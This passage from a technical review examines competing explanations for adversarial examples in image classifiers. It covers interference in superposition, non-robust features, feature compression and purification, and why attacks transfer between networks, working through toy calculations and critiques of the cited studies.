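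Other experiments suggest the opposite. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training tends to produce low-rank, sparse weights, and that encouraging such weights improved robustness, though less than adversarial training did. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that low-rank language models lost less accuracy under attack. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) found no reliable link between rank and robustness, though in its adversarial training experiments, pushing the weights towards high rank gave better robust accuracy than pushing them towards low rank or leaving them alone.

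These results may conflict because the methods do different things to the largest singular values. Langenberg and colleagues penalised the sum of the singular values, which shrinks the large ones as well as removing the small ones. Training within a fixed low rank lets the large ones grow. Deleting the small ones, as in standard factorisation, leaves the largest unchanged.

Singular values measure how strongly a layer amplifies a perturbation, but not whether the amplified change pushes towards a wrong answer. In the table above, the four-class network in two dimensions and the three-class network at 120° both have a condition number of 1, but only the first is fragile. To predict which network is fragile, we need to know how the class directions are arranged in the space, which the interference account describes.

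### Feature compression

"Compression" has another meaning in work that began with *Trust but Verify* (2019), which argued that classifiers are unavoidably fragile because they base their decisions on a compressed version of their input. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) apply this argument to specific networks in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*. They compare each network with an ideal classifier that picks the class of the nearest valid example.

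The first case has d classes with one example each, and every example is a list of d random numbers. A linear network must give each example a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The weight vector for a class must therefore be perpendicular to the other d − 1 examples, which leaves it only one possible direction. An example has a length of about √d, but its component along that direction is typically about 1, so an attacker can change the answer with a perturbation whose size doesn't grow with d. The examples are about √(2d) apart, and the ideal classifier withstands any change up to about half that distance, or 71 for d = 10,000.

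Gao and colleagues use this case to criticise the linearity account. Both the ideal classifier and the network resist random noise better than they resist an attack, by a factor of about √d. Because both have this gap, it can't explain why the network is so much more fragile than it needs to be.

Their experiments also include a network with a hidden layer that is fragile without superposition. Each input is a sum of 12 random directions, each with a plus or minus sign, and the label is the last sign. The network has 3,000 linear hidden units, so it has plenty of dimensions. Twenty of 50 training runs reached perfect accuracy, and in 18 of those the weights closely matched the direction that the theory predicts. For these 18, the theory predicted that the network could withstand, on average, a perturbation 33% as large as the ideal classifier could. The figure calculated from the trained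 weights was 36%.

The mechanism is close to the reverse of interference, because a network can remove interference by making its slope steeper. Suppose a network stores fur and stripes along directions of length one with a dot product of 0.9. A readout along the fur direction also picks up stripes at 90% of their strength. A readout perpendicular to the stripes direction picks up none, but it must be 2.3 times as long to report fur at full strength, so it reacts 2.3 times as strongly to a perturbation along its own direction. Shi and colleagues also distinguish the direction that stores a feature from the one that reads it. Gao and colleagues' networks remove interference completely in this way, with a steeper slope as the result.

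Whether the attacked inputs count as adversarial examples depends on how we define the correct label. The attack changes the twelfth coefficient from +1 to −1 and moves the other eleven away from ±1. If the label is the sign of the twelfth coefficient, the network's changed output is correct. The output is wrong only if the altered input takes the label of the nearest valid example. Stevinson and colleagues recompute the label from the altered input, and under that rule this network would have no weakness.

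For general networks, Gao and colleagues measure compression as cos θ, where θ is the angle between the network's gradient and the line to the nearest example of another class. Tanay and Griffin's formula for boundary tilting uses nearly the same quantity, but with class averages in place of the nearest example. In a linear classifier, a small cosine guarantees that the boundary is much closer than the other class, whether the cosine is small because of too few dimensions, overfitting, or a direction in which the data barely vary. Calling compression the "root cause" is therefore too strong, because the angle describes the fragility without explaining what produced it.

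The evidence from real images is mixed. Gao and colleagues erased part of the upper stroke from five handwritten 7s until a network read them as 1s, and took half of that change as the amount needed to change a person's reading. The smallest attacks they found were 25% to 82% of this amount, and the prediction was close for four of the five digits. On ImageNet, they compared four photographs of springer spaniels with the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds. The predicted attack sizes were 3% to 8% of half the distance between the photographs, and the measured sizes were 6% to 8%. But the pair with the 3% prediction had the largest measured value, and all four attacks had almost the same absolute size, between 5.80 and 5.87. The attack's settings may have fixed that size, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about the angle.

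## Can interference explain non-robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues trace fragility to patterns in the data, while the interference account traces it to the way a network stores features. The two ideas could fit together in three ways:

- **Same features.** Photographs may contain many more faintly predictive patterns than a layer has dimensions. Training packs these patterns into superposition, so the fragile patterns in the data are the features that crowd the hidden layer.
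- **Fragile storage.** A pattern may be robust in the photographs but become fragile in a network that stores it in a direction overlapping with others.
- **Separate causes.** Some attacks may reverse fragile patterns while others exploit overlaps, so that removing one weakness leaves the other.

Non-robust features and interference can each make a classifier fragile without the other. In Ilyas and colleagues' example of two Gaussian clouds, a linear classifier with no hidden layer relies on a fragile coordinate. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier, the inputs are robust evidence for their classes, and the fragility appears only when the network has too few dimensions. It is still an open question how the two are related in networks trained on photographs.

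### One pattern, stored two ways

Stevinson and colleagues argue for fragile storage, meaning that the same feature could be robust if a network encodes it at right angles to the directions that decide between classes, but brittle if it interferes with them. Suppose a network has learned about stripes because it must recognise zebras. If the stripe direction is perpendicular to the dog direction minus the cat direction, adding faint stripes to a photograph doesn't affect the choice between dog and cat. If its dot product with that difference is −0.5, adding the same stripes at strength 0.1 lowers the dog logit by 0.05 relative to the cat logit.

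If this rule is taken literally, a feature is robust only for decisions in which the network doesn't use it. A feature that helps to tell dogs from cats has to move the dog and cat logits apart. Storing the feature well can keep other features from disturbing it, but an attacker can still change the feature itself.

How a network stores a robust pattern can therefore make it fragile, but no way of storing a pattern can make it robust if it is fragile in the data. If a network relies only on the earlier coordinate, which is always 0.01 times the label, it will fail when that coordinate changes by 0.02, even if the coordinate has a dimension of its own.

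The data still matter in this account, because they influence how a network arranges its features. When Stevinson and colleagues made pairs of inputs occur together in their toy task, training placed the members of each pair at right angles, while inputs that occurred independently ended up at arbitrary angles. Changing a dataset could therefore make a network more robust by changing how it stores the same patterns.

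### Contaminated features

The hardest result for the interference account to explain is that a network can learn correct labels from mislabelled attacked images. A comment by Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, helps show why. Goh considered features that are weighted sums of the pixels, a·x, rescaled to have a variance of 1. Under an ℓ2 attack, such a feature's average match with the label is

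(match on ordinary data) − ε · ‖a‖ / (standard deviation of a·x).

The second term is large for directions in which images barely vary. Goh calculated both terms for the principal directions of CIFAR-10's truck and frog images. The directions that captured fine detail were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction stood out as both useful and fragile. Goh then built useful, fragile features in two ways.

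One was an ensemble, which Goh built by taking all the directions below a chosen level of robustness, giving each the sign that matched the label, and adding them up. Each direction alone is weak evidence, but the sum is useful and still fragile.

The other was a contaminated feature, which mixes a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one, like x₁ + 100x₃ from earlier. Goh saw this as a flaw in the definition of a non-robust feature.

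Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows contaminated features, but argued that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as the explanation. If contaminated features were the explanation, an attack would reverse only the useless part of each feature, so a new network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and then fail on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on real attacks did far better than chance on those photographs.

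### Is interference a form of contamination?

A readout in superposition closely resembles a contaminated feature. It contains the feature's own value plus a small multiple of each feature that overlaps with it, such as x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.2x₃ + … . If x₁ is robust and predicts the class, while the other features are unrelated to the class, the overlap terms are fragile and useless for prediction. Interference would then explain why an attack succeeds, but not why a new network can learn from the resulting adversarial examples.

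Gorton and Lewis suggest in one line that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they don't test this. A small calculation shows what would have to be true for this explanation to hold.

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and 100 features. Within each class, every feature varies independently with a variance of 1. The first feature, x₁, averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The first network scores an image as x₁ plus or minus 0.2 times each of the other 99 features. We would expect overlaps of about this size with 100 features in 20 dimensions. As in the earlier toy calculations, the attacker can change each feature directly by up to η. The attacker pushes every image towards the opposite class and gives it that class's label.

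Let μ be the list of feature averages for class +1, and let s be the signs of the first network's weights. The attacked images labelled +1 came from class −1, so their averages are −μ + ηs. Because the features vary equally and independently, the best linear classifier for the attacked images uses these averages as its weights. It classifies ordinary images better than chance only if

μ · (−μ + ηs) > 0, or η(μ · s) > ‖μ‖².

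The same condition determines whether the attack would move an average image across the boundary of the best classifier for the original data. So an attack that fools the first network teaches the correct labels only if it is also strong enough to fool the best possible classifier.

The table gives the smallest η that moves an average image across the first network's decision boundary, and the smallest η at which a new classifier learns the correct labels. In the last two rows, each of the other 99 features is weak evidence of the class, with an average of 0.1 or −0.1 in class +1 and the opposite sign in class −1.

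| Other 99 features | Fools the first network | Teaches the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the class | 0.048 | 1.00 |
| Weak evidence, overlaps have the right sign for 50 of 99 | 0.049 | 1.81 |
| Weak evidence, overlaps have the right sign for all 99 | 0.143 | 0.183 |

If the other features are unrelated to the class, teaching the new classifier the correct labels takes about 20 times the budget needed to fool the first network. At any budget in between, the new classifier learns the wrong labels. If all the overlaps have the right sign, the two budgets are close, and most attacks that fool the first network also teach the new classifier the correct labels.

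The interfering features must therefore be evidence for the target class itself, not just useful for recognising something else. A wheel detector, for example, is useful for recognising trucks. If its direction happens to overlap with "dog", an attacker can add faint wheels to a picture of a cat to get the answer "dog". A new network trained on such images would learn that wheels indicate dogs, which doesn't help with ordinary photographs.

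This requirement conflicts with Gorton and Lewis' explanation of why perturbations look like noise. They say that the attacked features are "totally unrelated" except that they are in superposition with the target. If that were literally true, the first row of the table would apply. They could reply that the features do predict the target class statistically, even though a person would see no relation between them.

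But then the overlaps also carry useful evidence. In the example, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time. Overlaps with unrelated features lower this to 67%, while overlaps that all have the right sign raise it to 91%. The overlaps with the right sign form an ensemble like Goh's, in which many weak pieces of evidence add up to a useful but fragile signal. Interference can therefore pass the mislabelling test if it combines useful non-robust features, and in that case the two accounts describe the same thing.

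We don't know whether real overlaps have the right signs. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, which is the right sign because the absence of one is weak evidence for the other. Stevinson and colleagues found arbitrary angles for independent inputs, which would not help interference explain non-robust features. In their image classifiers, similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" had similar directions. An attack from "truck" to "dog" might then add fur, which is real evidence for a dog. But these are directions for whole classes, and nobody seems to have checked the signs for hidden features.

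Interference with the wrong signs could still explain other attacks. Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. We would expect this if the perturbations exploited overlaps with unrelated features. Interference would then be a separate cause from non-robust features, at least for those attacks.

### Can a network pass the test without superposition?

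The mislabelling result doesn't require a shortage of dimensions. Kumano and colleagues proved that learning from perturbations can work in networks with a very wide hidden layer. The earlier *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves, for a network with one hidden layer trained on mutually orthogonal samples, that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn from them.

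*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* offers an explanation based on the position of the decision boundary. If all ordinary photographs lie on a flat sheet, training bends the first network's boundary so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamoles. The experimenter then pushes each cat down through the boundary and labels it "guacamole", and pushes each guacamole up through it and labels it "cat". A new network trained on these images bends its boundary to pass just above the lowered cats and just below the raised guacamoles. The original cats are above this boundary, so the new network correctly classifies them as cats.

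Nakkiran's attacks are a problem for this explanation. They also push images across the first network's boundary, yet a new network trained on those images did not learn the true classes. The dimpled manifold model would need another reason why only some ways of crossing the boundary are informative.

### Contamination from gradient descent

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) showed in *Feature Purification* that neurons can mix features even when there is room to keep them separate. In their model, an image with d pixels is a sum of a few patterns plus noise, and the patterns come from a set of d perpendicular directions. Each pattern counts for or against the label with similar weight. The hidden layer has more than d neurons, so the network doesn't need superposition.

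They proved that ordinary gradient descent nevertheless produces many neurons of the form

one pattern + a small amount of every other pattern.

The second part is a "dense mixture" of patterns. An ordinary image contains only a few of these patterns, so it barely activates the mixture, but an attacker can add a little of every pattern at once. Ignoring constant factors, a perturbation along the mixture activates it √d times as strongly as an ordinary image of the same length, or 100 times for d = 10,000. The trained network has nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data.

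The mixture forms because each step of gradient descent moves a neuron slightly towards the direction that best matches the label on average, and that direction combines all the patterns. Ordinary images hardly activate the mixture, so training on them creates no pressure to remove it.

This is contamination inside a neuron, but the contaminating patterns are still useful. Gradient descent gives each one a sign that matches how it counts towards the label, as the mislabelling test requires. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture in a footnote that adding dense mixtures to training images would resemble the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. They don't test this, and they point out that with enough noise, the mixture direction alone can't classify ordinary images well.

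Their result supports the view that storage can make robust patterns fragile, but the cause here is the training method, not a lack of dimensions, since the same network can store the same patterns robustly. In the model, adversarial training changes the weights only slightly, yet makes robust accuracy nearly perfect. The researchers saw a similar effect in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised its robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights kept much the same direction. Its clean accuracy was above 80% before and above 65% afterwards.

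*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) attributes the benefit of such purification to limiting which features an attack can affect. If each hidden unit responds to one feature, an attack affects only the features already active in the image, whereas if the units mix features, it can affect inactive ones too.

### Small patterns inside larger ones

The idea that non-robust and robust features have a common source predates the superposition account. In 2021, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon explored it in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They used "feature" for the response of a unit in a classifier's last hidden layer, and "pattern" for what the unit responds to in the image. A non-robust feature might be a response to an artefact of the dataset that has nothing to do with the object, or to a small part of a larger, recognisable pattern, such as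 the texture of a dog's nose. They called the second kind "entangled" with robust features.

To look for entangled features, they trained networks on attacked images with fixed wrong labels, so that relying on robust features would lower test accuracy. They then rebuilt the test photographs with the method used for the robust dataset, so that only robust features should be useful. A network that had learned only unrelated artefacts should have scored below chance on these images.

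The networks scored 11.1% to 14.3% on rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. The score depended on the robustness of the network used to rebuild the images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored 21.8% to 24.4%, about twice the rate for guessing. The ImageNet result is fairly strong evidence of entanglement if the rebuilt images contain only robust features. But Crawford and colleagues later found signs that this method leaves useful non-robust features in the images, and the networks could have used those directly.

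Entanglement between patterns in photographs could give the right signs to the overlaps that superposition creates between directions in a network. If a network stores dog noses and dog shapes in overlapping directions, an attacker who exploits the overlap adds real evidence for a dog. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also proposes that perturbations contain features of the classes that people can identify, and that this partly explains how networks learn from wrong labels.

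### A toy model that drops 70 features

If the fragile patterns in the data are also the features that crowd a network, adversarial training should reduce superposition by removing them. Elimadi tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), using the toy model of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi randomly designated 30 features as robust and the other 70 as non-robust, then multiplied the robust features' values by 6.0 and the non-robust features' values by 0.2. The attacker's ℓ2 budget was 10% of the average input's length.

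The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 features designated non-robust at all four sparsity levels tested, from 78% to 90%. The ordinarily trained model dropped no features at 88% and 90%. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training makes the model drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

The match is exact, but the design made it likely. At 90% sparsity, about three of the large features are active at a time, with values between 5.4 and 6. The average input therefore has a length of about 9.4, and the attacker's budget is about 0.9. A small feature's value never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can make an absent one look more than four times as strong as it ever is in clean data. At 78% sparsity, the budget is nearly seven times a small feature's largest value. The model therefore can't reliably recover the small features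 under attack.

Training also does little to make the toy model represent small features. It minimises squared error, and ignoring a small feature adds only 1/900 as much error as ignoring a large one. The fragile features in this experiment are therefore also the unimportant ones. Ilyas and colleagues study features that are fragile but very useful for predicting a label, whereas the toy model has no labels because its task is reconstruction. Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates their distinction between robust and non-robust features.

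When Elimadi gave all 100 features the same distribution, the adversarially trained model still dropped more of them than the ordinary one. Elimadi attributes this to distinct classes of features, but no feature in that dataset was more fragile than any other. The result fits better with the idea that adversarial training increases the penalty for superposition, whatever the features are.

Elimadi's finding that the dropped features interfered more than the retained ones has a further problem. The stated formula uses WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden dimensions, but the overlaps between features are in the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW. The off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ can all be zero even when features overlap. This happens with three unit vectors at 120° to each other in a plane, where every pair has an overlap of −½. Elimadi also normalised W before measuring interference. If that gave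 every feature direction the same length, the interference measured for the dropped features came from directions that were originally less than 0.01 long and had almost no effect on the model.

The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding faint features. But Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that, in their setting, adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features without removing any. In a real network, training could do both, discarding the features that are too fragile to save and storing the rest more cleanly.

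### Should the robust dataset reduce superposition?

An ordinary network trained on Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset becomes partly robust without seeing any attacks, which offers another way to study the relationship. If fragile patterns in the images cause superposition, removing them should leave the network with fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. If fragility comes from how the network stores features, the network could instead keep as many features but arrange them so that their interference does less harm. If the causes are separate, the network could become more robust with no change in superposition.

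Nobody seems to have measured superposition in such a network. The best comparison would be with a network trained on the non-robust dataset, the control in the original experiment. Both networks would be trained normally on rebuilt images, so training on attacks could not explain any difference between them. Results from adversarial training would be harder to interpret, because it can also shrink the weights and so lower some measures of superposition.

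A small difference would be hard to interpret. If Crawford and colleagues are right that useful non-robust features survive in the robust dataset, storing them would still help the network classify. Removing patterns could also make the remaining features sparser, and in toy models sparser features lead to more superposition. Counting features would also miss a change in their arrangement, so a test of the storage explanation would have to measure how much the remaining overlaps affect the choice between classes.

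## Why do attacks transfer between models?

An attack built on one network often fools others with different starting weights, training data or architectures. Each of the three accounts proposes a mechanism for this transfer, so we can use it to compare them directly.

Suppose an attacker knows network A and wants to fool network B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the same margin, the target class's logit minus the source class's, in the two networks. The best small ℓ2 attack on A points along g_A. If its size is ε, it raises B's margin by about

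ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack built on B itself would raise the margin by ε‖g_B‖, so the transferred attack needs 1/cos φ times the budget to do the same damage. If the two gradients were unrelated, the attack would work no better on B than random noise, which on CIFAR-10 needs about 55 times the budget. Attacks often transfer at ordinary budgets, so the gradients of separately trained networks must line up far better than chance. The accounts differ over why.

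### Similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that if networks are nearly linear, adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space. A perturbation then works on any model if it is large enough and has a positive dot product with that model's gradient. To explain why different models also choose the same wrong class, they suggest that all networks trained by current methods resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so the attacks that work on it barely change.

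They tested this on MNIST by attacking a maxout network and giving the images that fooled it to two shallow models:

| Second model | Gave the maxout network's wrong answer | Gave the same wrong answer, among images that fooled both |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Softmax regression misclassified about 65% of these images and the RBF network about 29% (the first column divided by the second). Attacks on a deep network therefore often fool a model with no hidden layer, and the two models usually pick the same wrong digit.

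Some digits resemble each other, which weakens the agreement as evidence for shared linearity. If an altered 4 fools two models, both may well answer "9", whatever caused the errors. Even the RBF network, which responds to distance from a stored centre, agreed with the maxout network on more than half of their shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, though they accept that their hypothesis doesn't account for every shared mistake. The resemblance between digits could also explain the agreement.

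They also trained an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each from a different random seed. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on attacks designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% on attacks designed against only one. Differences between seeds hardly mattered here, although the perturbation budget of 0.25 was large.

The weak point is the claim that deep networks resemble a linear classifier. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, note that later researchers did not find the proposed alignment between perturbations and weights in models trained on ImageNet. Even where models learn similar weights, that similarity needs explaining, and the obvious reason is that the models learn from the same patterns in the data.

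### The same fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features. These features belong to the data distribution, so two classifiers trained on separate samples from it are likely to learn many of the same ones. An attack on one classifier that alters those shared features will then affect the other. Tramèr and colleagues had already found that the sets of adversarial directions for different models overlap considerably, and Ilyas and colleagues propose that the shared directions are shared non-robust features.

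This predicts that attacks on a ResNet-50 should more often fool architectures that are better at learning the non-robust features the ResNet-50 uses. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their fixed-target dataset, in which only the attacks on a ResNet-50 link the images to useful labels, and measured their accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also trained the same architectures normally and measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the attacks were also fooled by them more often. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if the second network predicted the attacker's chosen class.

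Five architectures are a small sample, and an architecture that processes images much as a ResNet-50 does might score high on both measures for some other reason. Nakkiran's attacks fit the same pattern, since they didn't transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them. Crawford and colleagues don't provide independent support, because their measure assumes that attacks which affect other networks use shared predictive features.

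Shared interference could also produce the link between learning and transfer but, as worked out earlier, only if the overlapping features are themselves evidence for the target class.

### Networks that differ by a rotation

Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because correlations in the data lead networks to arrange their features in similar ways, which gives them similar weaknesses. They prove that two networks share the same best attack if their feature arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection.

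In their toy classifier, the best attack from class s to class t points along g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s), where W_e compresses the input and w_c is the direction of class c. Suppose a second network has the compression matrix QW_e and class directions Qw_c, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ = I. Its best attack points along

g′ = (QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) = g.

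In the earlier network with four classes pointing right, up, left and down, the attack from the first class to the second was (−1, 1, 1, −1). Rotating all four directions by 90 degrees doesn't change this attack. But if the second and third classes swap places, making the order right, left, up and down, the best attack becomes proportional to (−1, 1, 0, 0). The cosine between the two attacks is 0.71, so the first attack must be about 1.4 times as large as the second to have the same effect on the new network.

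The same cancellation applies to every logit, since (Qw_c) · (QW_e x) = w_c · W_e x, so the two networks compute the same function and share every attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version, in which any invertible matrix can transform the hidden layer as long as the readout weights undo the change. For example, halving the first hidden number and doubling every weight that multiplies it would raise the cosine between two class directions at 0° and 45° from 0.71 to 0.89 without changing any logit.

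Transfer therefore doesn't require similar overlaps. In Stevinson and colleagues' trained toy networks, each class's readout direction nearly matches the direction that stores its evidence, which rules out this kind of rescaling, and the overlaps almost completely determine the function. Two deep classifiers, however, could share every attack and still have different overlaps between their class directions.

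### What correlated data do to the toy network

Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks on three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, inputs from two classes formed pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes were arranged in a ring, and a random stretch of it was more active in each example, so neighbouring classes tended to occur together.

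They measured how similar two networks' arrangements were by correlating the cosines between all pairs of class directions, and averaged the result over 45 pairs of networks trained from different seeds. They then attacked one network in each pair and tried the attacks on the other.

| Inputs | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 30 in 10 | Similarity, 90 in 30 | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
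| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 98% |

A short calculation helps explain the 5%. Suppose two networks each spread M class directions evenly over d dimensions, but the two arrangements are unrelated. The cosine between their best attacks is then about d/M on average, or 0.29 for seven classes in two dimensions. The attacks share the evidence for the source and target classes. The rest of each attack is interference, which differs between the networks and averages out. An attacker who used only the shared part would tend to change the input's correct class as well as the network's answer. So in this task, genuine adversarial examples should transfer well only if the networks also share their interference.

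The three conditions also use different test inputs, which may exaggerate the effect. When neighbouring classes are active together, the two leading classes may often have nearly equal evidence, so a small perturbation could change almost any network's prediction. Testing all the networks on the same uncorrelated inputs would remove this difference.

The result also fits the non-robust-feature account. In the ring, activity in one class's inputs makes its neighbours more likely to be the correct class. The interfering inputs therefore help to predict the label in the same data that produced 98% transfer.

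### Class arrangements in image classifiers

Image classifiers trained from different seeds also arrange their classes similarly. On CIFAR-10, the cosines between classes correlated across networks at 0.99 when the final layer had two neurons and at 0.80 when it had ten. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.92 at every width on CIFAR-100, and between 0.90 and 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that these arrangements reflect which classes share visual features.

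They don't report how often attacks transfer between these classifiers, so their toy result remains untested on real images. The correlation also doesn't account for the size of the overlaps, which were too small in the ten-neuron CIFAR-10 networks to create much interference for an attacker to exploit.

Another of their experiments suggests a better test. They took a vision transformer already trained on more than 14 million images, gave it a narrow final layer and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 to nearly 100% accuracy. The class directions were about equally spaced, but their order varied at random from one initialisation to the next. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange the classes similarly because they tend to confuse the same pairs. The fine-tuned transformer makes almost no mistakes, so it has no such pairs to influence the order.

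If attacks work mainly through interference between class directions, they should transfer poorly between these fine-tuned networks, because an overlap that helps the attacker in one network may be absent or reversed in another. If they instead alter patterns that all the networks learned from photographs, the order of the classes should matter little. For example, even if one network places "truck" next to "ship" and another places it next to "horse", an attack that adds patterns typical of ships should push both towards "ship" if they share those patterns.

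This test works only if the final layer is narrow. In a ten-neuron layer, ten equally spaced directions can all have the same pairwise dot product, so swapping any two classes is a reflection. By the rotation proof, nothing in the final layer would then stop attacks from transferring. Attacks should therefore transfer well with ten neurons under either explanation, but with two neurons they should transfer poorly if they come from interference between class directions and well if they come from shared patterns.

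Nobody seems to have measured how well attacks transfer between the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks. The closest evidence comes from attacks built on a pretrained network and used against fine-tuned versions of it. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on vision transformers, using three pretraining methods, three fine-tuning methods and ten datasets. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on average. The pretrained network had never learned the new class directions, so the attacks could not have been tailored to the overlaps between them. This suggests that attacks would transfer well between the CIFAR-10 networks too.

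Good transfer would count against interference in the final layer, but not against interference in general, because all the fine-tuned networks start from the same weights and probably keep most of their hidden features, including any overlaps between them. Gupta and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a language model's hidden activations very little. Across 13 versions of one Llama model, the activations for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A stronger test would be to fine-tune transformers that different groups had pretrained separately.

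Two studies of shared pretraining favour the explanation that attacks transfer because models learn common patterns, though neither rules out common hidden geometry. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports that attacks built on CLIP's image encoders also harmed captioning and question-answering models with different image encoders. It suggests that the encoders share non-robust features because their pretraining matched images with text in similar ways. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also found a strong association between shared pretraining and transfer, but for one attack, a shared architecture mattered more. The paper leaves differences between training seeds to future work.

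### Does similarity inside the networks predict transfer?

If attacks transfer because networks arrange their features alike, a measure of internal similarity should predict which attacks transfer. Klause and Bunzel tested this with 20 convolutional networks and 14 kinds of attack. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks' layers relate the same inputs to one another and ignores rotations of the hidden layer. No attack showed a consistent correlation between similarity and transfer across all the networks. There were hints of a correlation for AlexNet and the VGG and DenseNet families, but none for ResNet or RegNet.

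A decision tree predicted the success of some attacks closely, but its inputs included the number of layers in each network and how similar the networks were. For most of the attacks, average success varied by only about three percentage points between networks, which made it easy to predict and made any correlation hard to detect.

The clearest pattern in Klause and Bunzel's results is that attacks built on small, simple networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer well, while those built on large ones such as RegNet_X_32GF tended to transfer poorly. The large networks were also the easiest to fool with attacks built on other networks. Similarity can't explain this pattern, because a similarity score is the same in both directions and so can't predict that an attack will transfer from AlexNet to RegNet but not back. The cosine in the opening formula is also symmetric, so the steepness of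 the target network, ‖g_B‖, and the size of its clean margin must matter too.

Gupta and colleagues compared attacks on the pixels with attacks that change a hidden layer directly. They trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. The pixel attacks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks the attacker had not used. The hidden-layer attacks mostly failed on those networks, with some success at the first layer.

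We would expect the failure if each network uses different coordinates for its hidden layer. If two hidden layers of 512 numbers differ by a random rotation, an attack along the first network's readout direction has, on average, about 3.5% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to help the correct class as to harm it. Pixel attacks still transfer between rotated networks, so the failure doesn't count against the interference account. This shows that attacks transfer when networks respond alike to changes in the image, even if their hidden numbers differ. Gupta and colleagues also used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 to 1.0. If their pixels ran from 0 to 1, these perturbations were large enough to draw visible parts of the target class, so the result may not apply to fainter perturbations.

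They speculate that hidden-layer attacks may transfer more easily as models grow, because some researchers believe that larger models converge on the same internal representation. The evidence for that is unsettled. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that it comes mainly from comparing which inputs models place close together, and that whether the overall geometry converges is still an open question. Two networks could place the same images close together and still have different overlaps between their features.

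Other results show that learned interference is not necessary for transfer. Attacks on the maxout network also fooled softmax regression, which has no hidden layer. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) finds that using hand-designed features does not defend a classifier against attacks transferred from neural networks. Training did not pack those features into a hidden layer, so the classifier and the network must share something else, most likely a sensitivity to the same patterns in the image.

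Transfer also depends on architecture, not only on shared data. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained a network to generate perturbations against one ResNet, and these transferred much better to other ResNets than to vision transformers. This is consistent with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who expect architectures to differ in which patterns they learn. Interference could explain it equally well if similar architectures arrange their features in similar ways.

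### Transfer between robust networks

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transfer more between robust networks than between ordinary ones. If non-robust features were the only reason for transfer, the opposite should happen, because adversarial training is supposed to stop networks from relying on those features. The paper also compared which parts of the input different classifiers were sensitive to under attack. The similarity was consistently positive among robust classifiers, even with different architectures, but near zero between ordinary classifiers and between ordinary and robust ones. Transfer followed the same pattern. Among robust classifiers, plain PGD transferred about as well as the strongest attack designed specifically to transfer.

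*Defense That Attacks* (2025) agrees that attacks transfer well between robust networks, but reports that attacks built on robust networks also work better against a wide range of other models than attacks built on ordinary ones. It attributes this to robust networks using features that correspond more closely to recognisable parts of the object, whereas an ordinary DenseNet relied heavily on feather textures and patches of background.

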